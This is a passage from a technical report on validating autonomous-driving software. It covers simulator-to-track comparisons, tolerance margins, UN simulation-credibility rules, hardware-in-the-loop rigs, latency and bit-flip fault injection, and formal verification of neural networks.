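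The car's scale also matters, because a model car weighs little, has no realistic suspension and was not driven at motorway speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues say the open-source simulator's graphics, which were not photorealistic, may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, and this seems reasonable. The study is good evidence that perception can reverse a test result in either direction, but it gives little indication of how often this happens with a production car.

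### A full-size car at GoMentum

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the Scenic and VerifAI tools to search for dangerous encounters with pedestrians in simulation. They then repeated selected cases at GoMentum Station, a test track in California, with a full-size car running the open-source driving system Apollo. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

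This is a good result for finding failures. When a tester runs the simulator's worst cases on the track, more than half will produce unsafe behaviour, a rate that random track testing is unlikely to match.

The second percentage is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a campaign runs 1,000 scenarios, 20 of them fail in simulation, and both percentages apply. About 12 of those 20 would also fail on the track, as would 6.7% of the 980 that passed, or about 65. Most of the real failures would therefore be among the scenarios that passed in simulation and that nobody examined further.

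The calculation is only an illustration, because Fremont and colleagues ran few cases and chose them deliberately. A typical pass in a large campaign is probably an uneventful drive, and far fewer than 6.7% of those would fail in reality. But the miss rate can be higher, as it was for pedestrian scenarios when Sorokin and colleagues compared two simulators.

The software and simulator used at GoMentum are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current car. The method is less dated, and an outsider judging a manufacturer's simulator needs the same two figures for the current release, the number of track runs, and an account of how the engineers chose those runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider it an open question whether mixed-reality results carry over to full-size vehicles.

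### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Engineers validate a simulator for a particular decision, because no simulator is accurate in general. Suppose a team uses simulation to decide whether a car always stops at least 2 metres short of a stationary lorry, on dry roads and from speeds up to 72 km/h. The simulator needs to predict the final gap to the lorry accurately, but errors in the colour of the sky matter only if they change when the car detects the lorry.

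The team then runs paired tests, driving a scenario on the track, recording what happened, and reproducing that run in the simulator. The track run comes first because track tests never go exactly to plan. If the car approached at 71 km/h instead of 72, or a dummy started moving a fifth of a second late, the simulation has to copy the deviation. Otherwise the comparison mixes the simulator's errors with errors in running the track test. Each scenario also needs several track runs, since a real car doesn't stop at exactly the same point twice. With only one run, engineers can check that the simulated result is plausible but can't separate the simulator's error from ordinary variation.

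Say ten pairs show that the simulated car stops on average 0.4 metres further from the lorry than the real one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Subtracting 0.4 metres from every simulated gap would correct the average, but many individual runs would still be too optimistic. A statistical tolerance limit allows for the spread:

safety margin = 0.4 + 2.91 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 metres

The factor 2.91 comes from standard tables for ten tests. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar runs overstate the gap by less than 1.9 metres. A simulated run must then end at least 3.9 metres from the lorry to pass. With 30 pairs and the same average and spread, the factor falls to 2.22 and the required gap to about 3.5 metres.

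The team should decide before the tests how large an error it will accept, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one that the simulator meets. With a limit of 1 metre, this simulator would fail validation, even though its average error is 40 centimetres.

Matching a real car in paired tests doesn't validate a simulator outside the conditions tested, partly because two errors can cancel each other. Suppose the simulated car waits 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the real car waits 0.8 seconds and brakes at 4.8 m/s². Both stop in about 17 metres from 9.6 m/s, but from 20 m/s the real car needs about 58 metres and the simulated car about 53.

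| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 18.3 m | 18.4 m |
| 108 km/h | 105 m | 117.8 m |

The simulated and real stopping distances agree to within 10 centimetres at 36 km/h, but at 108 km/h the real car needs almost 13 metres more. Engineers would have found both errors at the lower speed if they had measured the delay and the braking rate separately. The simulation of Lambertenghi and colleagues' model car may have had a related problem. It reproduced the car's turning circle much more accurately to the right than to the left, and the researchers suspect that it was calibrated using right turns.

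Stopping distance changes smoothly with speed, so tests at several speeds help predict it at the speeds between them. Perception tests can't be relied on in this way, because a network's response can change abruptly with a small change in the image. The simulator may also reproduce a white lorry at noon but not the glare around the same lorry at sunset. Paired simulated and real tests therefore need to include the lighting, weather and objects that the simulator will be used for. The most informative pairs are near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small simulation error can change the result.

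Suppliers can validate parts of a simulator in advance. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes how the simulator company rFpro checks its models of lighting, fog and cloud against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experimental data. It then documents the range of conditions in which each model holds. This gives a carmaker a better starting point, but an accurate camera model doesn't show that a particular driving network will react to simulated images as it would on the road, which only the carmaker can test.

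### Credibility under the UN rules

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that simulation results carry over to real vehicles. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has assessors look at five properties of the virtual toolchain (the simulator, its models and supporting software).

| Property | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the toolchain simulate, and what are the risks of relying on it? |
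| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? |
| Usability | Do its users have the training they need, and does the organisation manage the tool properly? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this assessment and this ODD? |

A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex of credibility principles for simulation. The UN rules on driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 extend the idea to physical tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required manufacturers to show that their track and road tests are credible too.

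For simulation, the draft mainly asked for documentation. London lists what manufacturers have to record about a toolchain:

- the uses it is suitable for, and its limitations
- its assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- numerical estimates of its errors
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any discrepancy between simulation and reality

The team with the lorry would thus have to report its ten pairs, the 1.9-metre margin and the restriction to dry roads below 72 km/h, and explain why the simulated car stops too early. Two weeks before the vote, a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain separately. This matters because a company may use one simulator for planning and another for perception, and evidence that validates one does not validate the other.

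Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests in addition to the documents. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under guidance the European Commission proposed in April, assessors' own virtual confirmatory tests should also stay within what the toolchain can do.

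According to London, the draft rules do not specify how accurate a simulator must be and require only that its quality be proportionate to the risk. London suggests this is because accuracy depends heavily on how a user configures a simulator, which makes toolchains hard to compare. London's employer sells simulators and gains from stricter expectations, but the explanation is plausible. The 1.9-metre margin, for example, applies to one car, one manoeuvre and one road surface, so a universal limit in metres would make little sense.

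Without a limit, though, two manufacturers could submit similar evidence and get different verdicts from different authorities. Guidance may narrow the differences. A draft from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers frameworks for simulation credibility but adds no new obligations, and was still being revised in September. Also in May, regulators and industry representatives discussed extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most wanted to start from the driverless-vehicle text, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

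## Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects the car's real computer to a simulation to find failures that the hardware causes. Some tests also include a real sensor or a whole car. Most simulation campaigns run the driving software on desktop machines or in a data centre, where it has ample computing power and the simulation can pause until it finishes. In a car, the same software runs on a smaller computer and must keep up with traffic.

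### One cycle of a rig

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used a typical research rig with an estimated hardware cost below $5,000. A workstation runs the driving simulator CARLA. An Ethernet cable connects it to an NVIDIA Jetson, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, which runs the driving software. One cycle goes like this:

1. The simulator moves all road users forward by one time step and draws what the test car's cameras would see.
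2. The workstation sends the pictures to the Jetson, ten times a second for each of up to six cameras.
3. On the Jetson, a neural network detects the road users, a planner picks a path, and a controller works out steering, throttle and braking.
4. The Jetson returns its commands, 100 times a second.
5. The simulator applies the latest command to the simulated car and begins the next step.

The test loop has to run on a real-time clock, so that a tenth of a second in the simulation takes a tenth of a second in the laboratory. If the simulator falls behind, the driving computer gets extra time for each decision and the test becomes too easy. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Autonomous Driving Simulation Without Real-Time Constraints* describes a rig without this requirement. Such a rig can show whether the software runs on the hardware and gives sensible outputs, but not whether the outputs arrive in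 time.

A hard real-time system guarantees that it meets every deadline, while a soft real-time system only keeps pace in normal operation. CARLA is built on a video game engine and can offer only soft real time. In *vEDGAR*, Gehrke, Brecht and colleagues (2025) examined how close CARLA comes to hard real time on the computing hardware of EDGAR, an automated Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich. They moved the lidar simulation to the graphics processor to speed it up, then compared the average time between readings, one sensor at a time.

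| Sensor | Real van | Rig |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, reduced picture size | 50 ms | 52 ms |
| Rotating lidar | 100 ms | 130 ms |
| Forward-facing lidar | 100 ms | 160 ms |
| Satellite positioning | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Motion sensor in the rotating lidar | 10 ms | 100 ms |

The simulated camera ran at nearly its real rate, but the other sensors delivered fewer readings per second than they do in the van, which tends to reduce the load on the driving computer. The forward-facing lidar is a partial exception, because each simulated scan contained twice as much data as a real one. The rig also added load, because its stand-ins for the sensor software used about 2.7 processor cores on that computer, compared with 0.6 for the real software. Gehrke and colleagues drove laps of a city block with empty streets, with traffic, and with traffic and crowds, and found that the computer never limited the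 driving. That is encouraging, but the rig reduced the load in some ways and increased it in others, so the result doesn't measure how much spare computing capacity the van has.

Gehrke and colleagues also found a fault in the rig that an engineer could easily mistake for a fault in the car. When the lidar simulation overran its time step, requests queued up, and old lidar data arrived with a fresh timestamp. Driving software that relies on the timestamp will then calculate an out-of-date position for a moving car. They avoided this problem by letting separate simulators run at their own pace while keeping the positions of road users synchronized.

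### Feeding a simulated world to a real sensor

Engineers can inject simulated input at several points along the sensor's signal path. The later the point, the less of the sensor they test.

| Method | What the test includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A screen in front of the camera | Lens, image chip, camera software | Real brightness and depth |
| Images injected as data | Perception network and everything after it | Lens and image chip |
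| Object lists on the vehicle's data bus | Planning and control | The whole sensor, with any network inside it |

*Testing of ADAS Functions on a Steerable ViL Full Vehicle Test Bench* (Rautenberg, Piecha and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a production Ford Kuga that used a different method for each type of sensor. In the luggage compartment, a second camera identical to the car's own filmed a screen, and a box of spare ultrasonic sensors received artificial signals. The researchers bypassed the radar by putting a list of objects onto the vehicle's data bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between a car's control units. A cruise-control test on this car therefore cannot show whether the radar would have detected the vehicle ahead. The camera test covers more of the sensing process, but an ordinary screen cannot reproduce the dazzle of a low sun.

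Cardozo and Hlavác (2025) built another camera rig, CHASE, to validate front cameras for driver assistance, and describe it in *CARLA Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Environment for Autonomous Driving*. The rig connects CARLA to a vehicle data bus, and they judged its results comparable to the camera's real-world performance. The comparison covers only their camera and set-up, so a camera with a different lens or image chip needs a separate comparison.

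Injected data can also bypass sensor drivers, the software that reads each sensor and passes on its data. Gehrke and colleagues replaced EDGAR's sensor drivers because connecting to every sensor's own interface would have taken too much work. Their rig therefore won't show whether a real driver loses or reorders images when the computer is busy.

Some tests need no simulator. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes replaying recorded sensor messages on the vehicle's own hardware and distorting them on the way. These runs are open-loop, so they can't show whether the car would crash, but they do show which distortions take too long to compute in real time. The testers remove those before trying the rest on a moving vehicle.

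### Delays and overloaded computers

In the lorry example, where the car drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², an extra 0.1 seconds of delay makes the car travel 3 metres further before it stops. A car that would have stopped right at the lorry's bumper instead hits the lorry at √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

Extra delay can come from unexpected components. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median delay of 60 milliseconds between a small vehicle's camera and its motors, most of it from the wireless camera link. A faster neural network would have reduced the delay very little, and benchmarking the network alone would not have revealed the cause.

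Functions that share a computer also slow each other down. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench for a central car computer, with an emergency brake that triggers when a camera detects a person. Raising the camera's rate from two to five pictures a second increased the delay of the brake signal, because object detection used more of the computing power. The delay grew again when a car-following function was running. An engineer who tested each function alone would have measured shorter delays than occur when the functions run together in the car.

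Heat can have the same effect, since chips slow down when hot to prevent damage. Suppose a picture arrives every 50 milliseconds and the network needs 45 to process it. If the hot chip makes processing take 20% longer, the network needs 54 milliseconds and falls 4 milliseconds further behind with each picture. If the software processes every picture in order, after ten seconds it is about three-quarters of a second behind, in which time a car at 30 metres per second travels 22 metres. If it always takes the newest picture and discards the rest, the delay stays roughly constant. Both versions behave identically on a fast desktop computer. A rig test can reveal the difference if it lasts long enough for the chip to warm up, preferably in the kind of enclosure the chip will have in the car.

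Lost camera images are easier to study because a tester can discard images deliberately. Yuan and Kurdahi report how often a modular driving system completed three manoeuvres as the share of lost images rose.

| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

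At ten images a second, a 10% loss means one missing image per second on average. This barely affects following another car, because the scene changes slowly, but nearly half of the overtaking manoeuvres failed. A manufacturer that tested image loss only while following another car would greatly underestimate its effect on overtaking.

The network on the car's chip may also differ from the one its developers trained. To save time and memory, engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If those have to cover distances from 0 to 200 metres, each step is about 0.8 metres, and a small change in the picture can move the estimate across a braking threshold. A desktop test reveals this only if it runs the same compressed network, whereas a rig with the production software does so automatically. (Small differences in arithmetic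 also matter for mathematical proofs.)

Once engineers know a delay, they can imitate it on a desktop computer. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) holds the previous command in the CARLA simulator for another 50 to 200 milliseconds before a new one takes effect. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) times each decision and, if one takes longer than a simulation step, skips the next decisions and keeps the old command. Both methods allow far more runs than a hardware rig does. But timing decisions on a desktop only shows how long the desktop takes, so engineers still have to measure the delays on the car's own computer under a realistic load.

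### How much delay a miniature car tolerates

In *MMRHP*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the delay at which a driving system fails. They used a 1:28-scale car in an arena 4.2 metres square. A tracking system measures the car's position to within about a centimetre, and the simulator CARLA places a virtual copy of the car in a virtual town. The driving software Autoware receives only the virtual sensor data, and its commands go by radio to the real car.

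Before testing Autoware, they measured the delay that the platform itself adds.

| Part of the loop | Average delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the car's position | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Advancing the simulation | 28.7 ms | 23.2 ms |
| Producing virtual sensor data | 7.6 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Sending commands to the car | 8.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Platform in total | about 45 ms | |

Autoware's processing took another 15 milliseconds on average. Nearly all of the platform's variation came from the simulator, so an erratic steering response on this rig could easily be caused by CARLA rather than Autoware.

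Li and colleagues then delayed the commands further. The car stayed within about half a metre of its path with up to 20 milliseconds added, but with 40 milliseconds the error jumped to 19 metres and the car failed to make a turn. These distances evidently refer to the full-size virtual town, since the arena is much smaller. They put the breaking point at a total delay of about 49 milliseconds, but that figure appears to count only the added delay and the command link. With the rest of the platform and Autoware's processing included, the loop still worked at an average delay of roughly 81 milliseconds and failed at roughly 101.

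The sudden collapse is the useful result, because a tester who had tried only 10 and 20 milliseconds would have seen no change and might have expected a gradual decline at longer delays. The threshold probably doesn't apply to other vehicles, because the miniature car needed 0.85 seconds to complete most of a turn and its speed changed by about twice as much as the software commanded. The limit could also lie anywhere between the two tested values, and it may vary from run to run, since Li and colleagues report no repeated runs at each delay.

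In a final test with no added delay, Autoware drove for 98 seconds through an intersection with five other vehicles. It had no collisions, and its shortest time to collision was 1.06 seconds. One run is weak evidence of how often Autoware would get through without a collision, but the recording shows the riskiest moment, when the car drove through a gap in crossing traffic.

### What a flipped bit does to a network

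Radiation, heat and ageing can also flip a bit in a computer chip's memory or corrupt a calculation. These errors are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately, a technique called fault injection.

The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. A computer commonly stores a network weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the size of the number) and 23 for the fraction (its precise value). For a weight of 0.5, single flips have these results:

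| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The effect of a fault also depends on its location. An image network applies the same early weights at every position in the picture, so one wrong weight distorts an entire layer of intermediate results. The next layer mixes those results with others and spreads the error further. Errors can also disappear, because a ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero and a later layer may give the affected value hardly any weight. Engineers call a fault masked if it leaves the output unchanged. The dangerous case is silent data corruption, where the output is wrong but the program keeps running and raises no alarm.

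A bit flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the network. A flip in a register, which holds numbers during a calculation, may affect only one result. Yuan and Kurdahi injected flips into the registers of the main and graphics processors while the car drove in simulation. Flips did the least damage during perception, more during planning and the most during control. This makes sense, because a bad detection may be gone by the next image, while a bad steering command goes straight to the wheels.

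### TIARA

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, studied how flipped weights affect the motion of a car. Their method, TIARA, screens the faults on still images and then tests the worst ones in a closed loop. They applied it to YOLOP, a network that detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines, in lane centring, which holds the car in the middle of its lane, and emergency lane keeping, which steers it back when it drifts towards the edge. The nine scenarios covered a straight road, a bend and a car cutting in, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

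In the screening step, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights in turn. They ran three pictures from each scenario through the network and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved. Faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the estimate, partly because some of those layers serve other tasks, such as detecting vehicles. The sensitive layers were at the beginning and end of the network. The largest error was 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres on the bend and 1.3 metres with a car cutting in.

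In the second step, Hegde and colleagues took the 1,000 worst faults for each scenario and simulated 23 seconds of driving with each one. They judged the result by the steering angle, the sideways acceleration, passenger comfort and whether the car left its lane. The first three measures often looked alarming. At night with a car cutting in, 70% of the faults pushed the steering angle well above its normal peak. But only two faults in daylight, three at night and nine in rain took the car out of its lane, or 0.2% to 0.9% of those tested. In the other cases, the steering controller corrected the error in time.

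To turn that percentage into an accident rate, one would have to combine it with how often bits flip in the car's memory and how many of those flips the memory corrects. The tests used the worst faults from the screening, so the percentage is too high for bit flips in general. But the car in the lane-centring tests was moving at 12 km/h, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds.

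The choice of faults also limits the results. Hegde and colleagues flipped one bit per weight but don't specify whether it was the sign bit or the first bit of the exponent, and the two would have very different effects. A hardware defect can also damage many weights at once. *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), a master's thesis from the same university, the Politecnico di Torino, reports that corrupting whole rows or scattered clusters of YOLOP's weights did significantly more harm than corrupting single points. Lane lines were the most sensitive output. TIARA's single flips may therefore understate the damage from some defects, although Munir measured only the network's output, not a car's motion.

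Hegde and colleagues estimate that TIARA needs up to 43.2 times less computation than a closed-loop run for every weight. (A later passage gives a maximum of 42.3, but the hours they report support the higher figure.) TIARA saves time by replacing a 13- to 14.5-second computation with one that takes about a third of a second. However, nobody would run the exhaustive version, which would take at least 264,000 hours on one computer. The realistic alternative is to pick faults at random, and in their comparison random sampling found nearly the same share of critical faults. TIARA took 33 hours and random sampling 56, but TIARA's figure appears to leave out the screening, which took about 735 hours per scenario on a single processor core. Random sampling needs less computation to estimate how often faults matter, but the screening is worth running if engineers want to know which layers to protect.

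They then checked ten faults, five harmful and five harmless, on a rig. YOLOP ran on a Jetson, the steering controller ran on a separate real-time computer, and a workstation simulated the road. The harmful faults caused two lane departures both in simulation and on the rig, and the harmless faults caused none in either. The typical steering angle with harmful faults was about 19% larger on the rig. These results suggest that the simulation wasn't misleading, but ten runs can't confirm a failure rate below 1%, and the researchers still injected the faults through software. A flipped weight behaves much the same on a Jetson as on a desktop, but the rig adds real timing and real connections.

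### Whole cars on test benches

A rig can include the entire car. Rautenberg and colleagues used a bench at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology where drive shafts connect the wheel hubs of a Ford Kuga to electric machines that imitate road resistance. The car can steer without modification, and a computer simulates the tyres.

Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and traffic-sign recognition worked together on the bench, and the car adjusted its speed to a virtual vehicle ahead. Emergency braking for a stationary vehicle worked at 25 km/h. Because of the load on the machinery, the team didn't test higher speeds, where late braking does the most harm. Automatic parking started, but the car aborted it because the bench couldn't turn the wheels far enough.

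Some of the car's control units also went into error states. Rautenberg and colleagues suspect that missing acceleration data caused this, since a car's wheels turn on the bench while its body stays still. Modern cars compare readings from different sensors, so a rig has to imitate all the signals consistently, including ones that seem irrelevant to the function under test.

Two of the four people who wrote the article work for IPG Automotive, which supplied the simulation software and the equipment in the luggage compartment. The article concludes that such benches can validate production driver-assistance functions, but its results support only the narrower claim that several functions can be switched on and exercised there. It compares the bench with the same car on a real road only for the parking manoeuvre.

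An older experiment shows more clearly what a real car can add. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a 2019 Toyota RAV4 on rollers and had openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drive it. A laptop fed CARLA's images directly to openpilot's neural network and sent openpilot's commands to the car. The car's measured wheel speeds and steering angle then determined how its virtual copy moved.

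The car had to stop from 30 miles per hour behind a stationary vehicle. Beck and colleagues ran each combination of lighting, weather and vehicle type five times. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or close to one, while there was little sign of danger in the software-only runs. The network tended to overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the more it did so, the closer the car came to crashing (correlation of −0.89 over 45 runs). The simulated car responded more sharply to commands, which seems to have made up for the late braking.

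The simulated car matched the Toyota only in weight and steering ratio, and kept the wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y and most of CARLA's default settings. A more accurate model of the Toyota's brakes might have produced the same collisions, so the result doesn't prove that only a physical car could have revealed the problem. Because openpilot ran on a laptop, the experiment tested the response of a real car but not the timing of a production computer.

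Beck and colleagues also found a way to learn more from a few expensive runs. They moved the virtual car along a recorded path and checked only how well the network judged distance, so they needed neither a car nor a real-time clock. They tested 95 fog levels and 333 sun positions this way. The distance error began to grow at about 40% of CARLA's maximum fog, and they predicted crashes above about 60%. The fog levels where they predicted crashes are good candidates for the next session on the rollers.

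### Few runs, and one version at a time

Rigs run only in real time and each needs its own hardware, so testers can't do many runs. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes per run, including two for setup, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Even if all of them succeed, the zero-failure rule shows only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million runs, or 68 years on one rig.

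Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write fault scenarios, and estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to ten minutes per type of fault. For a campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total would fall from 440 hours to 203, nearly all of it spent on the runs. The manoeuvres ranked in the same order of difficulty in the generated tests as in the hand-made ones, but the success rates differed. With 10% of the pictures lost, for instance, overtaking succeeded in 62% of generated tests and 55% of hand-made ones.

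The test rig is best used for tests that need the hardware, such as finding the longest delay under full load or checking the reaction to a lost connection. Desktop simulation can cover ordinary traffic situations and most of the search for dangerous ones.

Test results can also become outdated, because a new chip, a device driver update or a slightly larger network can change the timing even if the car appears to drive the same in a desktop simulation. In the heat example, the network had only 5 milliseconds to spare, so an update that adds 6 milliseconds of processing would overload the computer even when it is cold. A manufacturer that updates its cars every few weeks has to repeat at least the timing and fault tests for each release, on every version of the computer still on the road.

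## Formal verification of a single neural network

A test run shows what a network does with one input. Formal verification covers every input in a set at once, including inputs that nobody would think of testing. An engineer gives a program called a verifier a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. The verifier then tries to settle whether

for every *x* in *X*, *f(x)* lies in *Y*

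A verifier checks whether every input in a set *X* gives a network output in a set *Y*. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*) or no answer. The result applies to the network alone, not to a vehicle that the network steers in a closed loop.

### Two typical properties

Researchers most often verify local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a photo as a stop sign. *X* then contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the photo by at most ε, and *Y* contains every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε = 3/255 means a change of up to three levels in either direction, which a person would hardly notice. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with seven options each, which makes about 10²⁵⁹⁶ images, far too many to test.

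The other classic example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use its 45 small networks as a benchmark. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score wins. One of the ten standard properties concerns a head-on encounter:

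- ***X*:** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.
- ***Y*:** "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so no turn would help. The property rules out absurd advice, but a proof of it doesn't show that the aircraft would miss each other.

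### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

A network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

*y* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*)

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose the property to prove is *y* ≤ 1.

The simplest method computes interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that each neuron can have. Both *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₂* − *x₁* lie between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval bounds allow both neurons to reach 1 at the same time, which would require *x₁* to be both larger and smaller than *x₂*.

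Linear relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Let *z* be the sum that enters a ReLU, with known bounds *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least zero, the ReLU passes *z* on unchanged, and if *u* is at most zero, the output is always zero. Verifiers call these neurons stable, and they need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with two straight lines. The upper line runs from zero at *z* = *l* to *u* at *z* = *u*:

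ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

For the lower line, the verifier can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 for both neurons, so the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

*y* ≤ (*x₁* − *x₂* + 1)/2 + (*x₂* − *x₁* + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which proves the property. Relaxation doesn't always work this well. The upper line here lies up to 0.5 above the ReLU curve, and such errors build up from layer to layer, so bounds tend to be loose for wide input sets and deep networks.

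### Exact encodings and branch and bound

An exact encoding describes each ReLU without any error. For a mixed-integer solver, a standard kind of optimisation program, the verifier introduces a switch *a* that is either 0 or 1. The neuron's output *h* then has to satisfy four conditions:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *ua*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 1 the conditions force *h* = *z*, and with *a* = 0 they force *h* = 0. The verifier adds the opposite of the property, here *y* > 1, and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. If *a* may also take values between 0 and 1, the four conditions allow exactly the region between the curve and the upper line of the linear relaxation, so the difficulty comes entirely from restricting the switches to 0 or 1.

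A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logic with arithmetic, so it can work with the two cases directly: either *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0.

Splitting into cases also solves the example. If *x₁* ≥ *x₂*, the second neuron outputs zero and *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*, which is at most 1. The other case is the mirror image, so the maximum is again 1. Linear relaxation had already settled this network, but it fails after a small change to the second neuron:

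*y* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

The true maximum is still 1, while relaxation gives an upper bound of *x₁* + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. It computes a bound, splits an unstable neuron into its two cases if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each case that remains unresolved.

| Case | Upper bound on *y* | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
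| All inputs | 1.5 | No |
| *x₁* ≤ *x₂* | 1 | Yes |
| *x₁* ≥ *x₂* | 1.5 | No |
| *x₁* ≥ *x₂* and *x₁* + *x₂* ≤ 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *x₁* ≥ *x₂* and *x₁* + *x₂* ≥ 1 | 1 | Yes |

The verifier needed three final cases instead of all four combinations of two switches. The saving can be much greater in larger networks, where one good bound can close a branch that contains billions of combinations.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives only 32 smaller sets, each with tighter bounds. Doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 values would give 2³⁰⁷² sets, so verifiers usually split neurons instead for images.

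### Sound, complete and slow

Researchers look for two qualities in a verifier, soundness and completeness (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*). A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A verifier that is also complete gives the right answer for every property of the kind it handles, given enough time and memory. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. When their bound is too loose, as with the value of 2 above, they can't determine whether the property is false. Branch and bound on ReLU networks is complete, because once every switch is fixed the remaining problem is linear.

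Nobody expects to find a complete method that is fast on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning that a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single neuron can check that condition:

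ReLU(C − A − B)

A single neuron can check a condition such as "A or B or not C". Its output is 1 if the condition fails (A and B are false and C is true) and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such neuron per condition outputs zero only when all the conditions hold. A few more neurons are needed to rule out fractional inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the output can be zero would then quickly solve 3-SAT.

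NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The competition's benchmarks include 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all of them. The difficulty also depends on how a network is built. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

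### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

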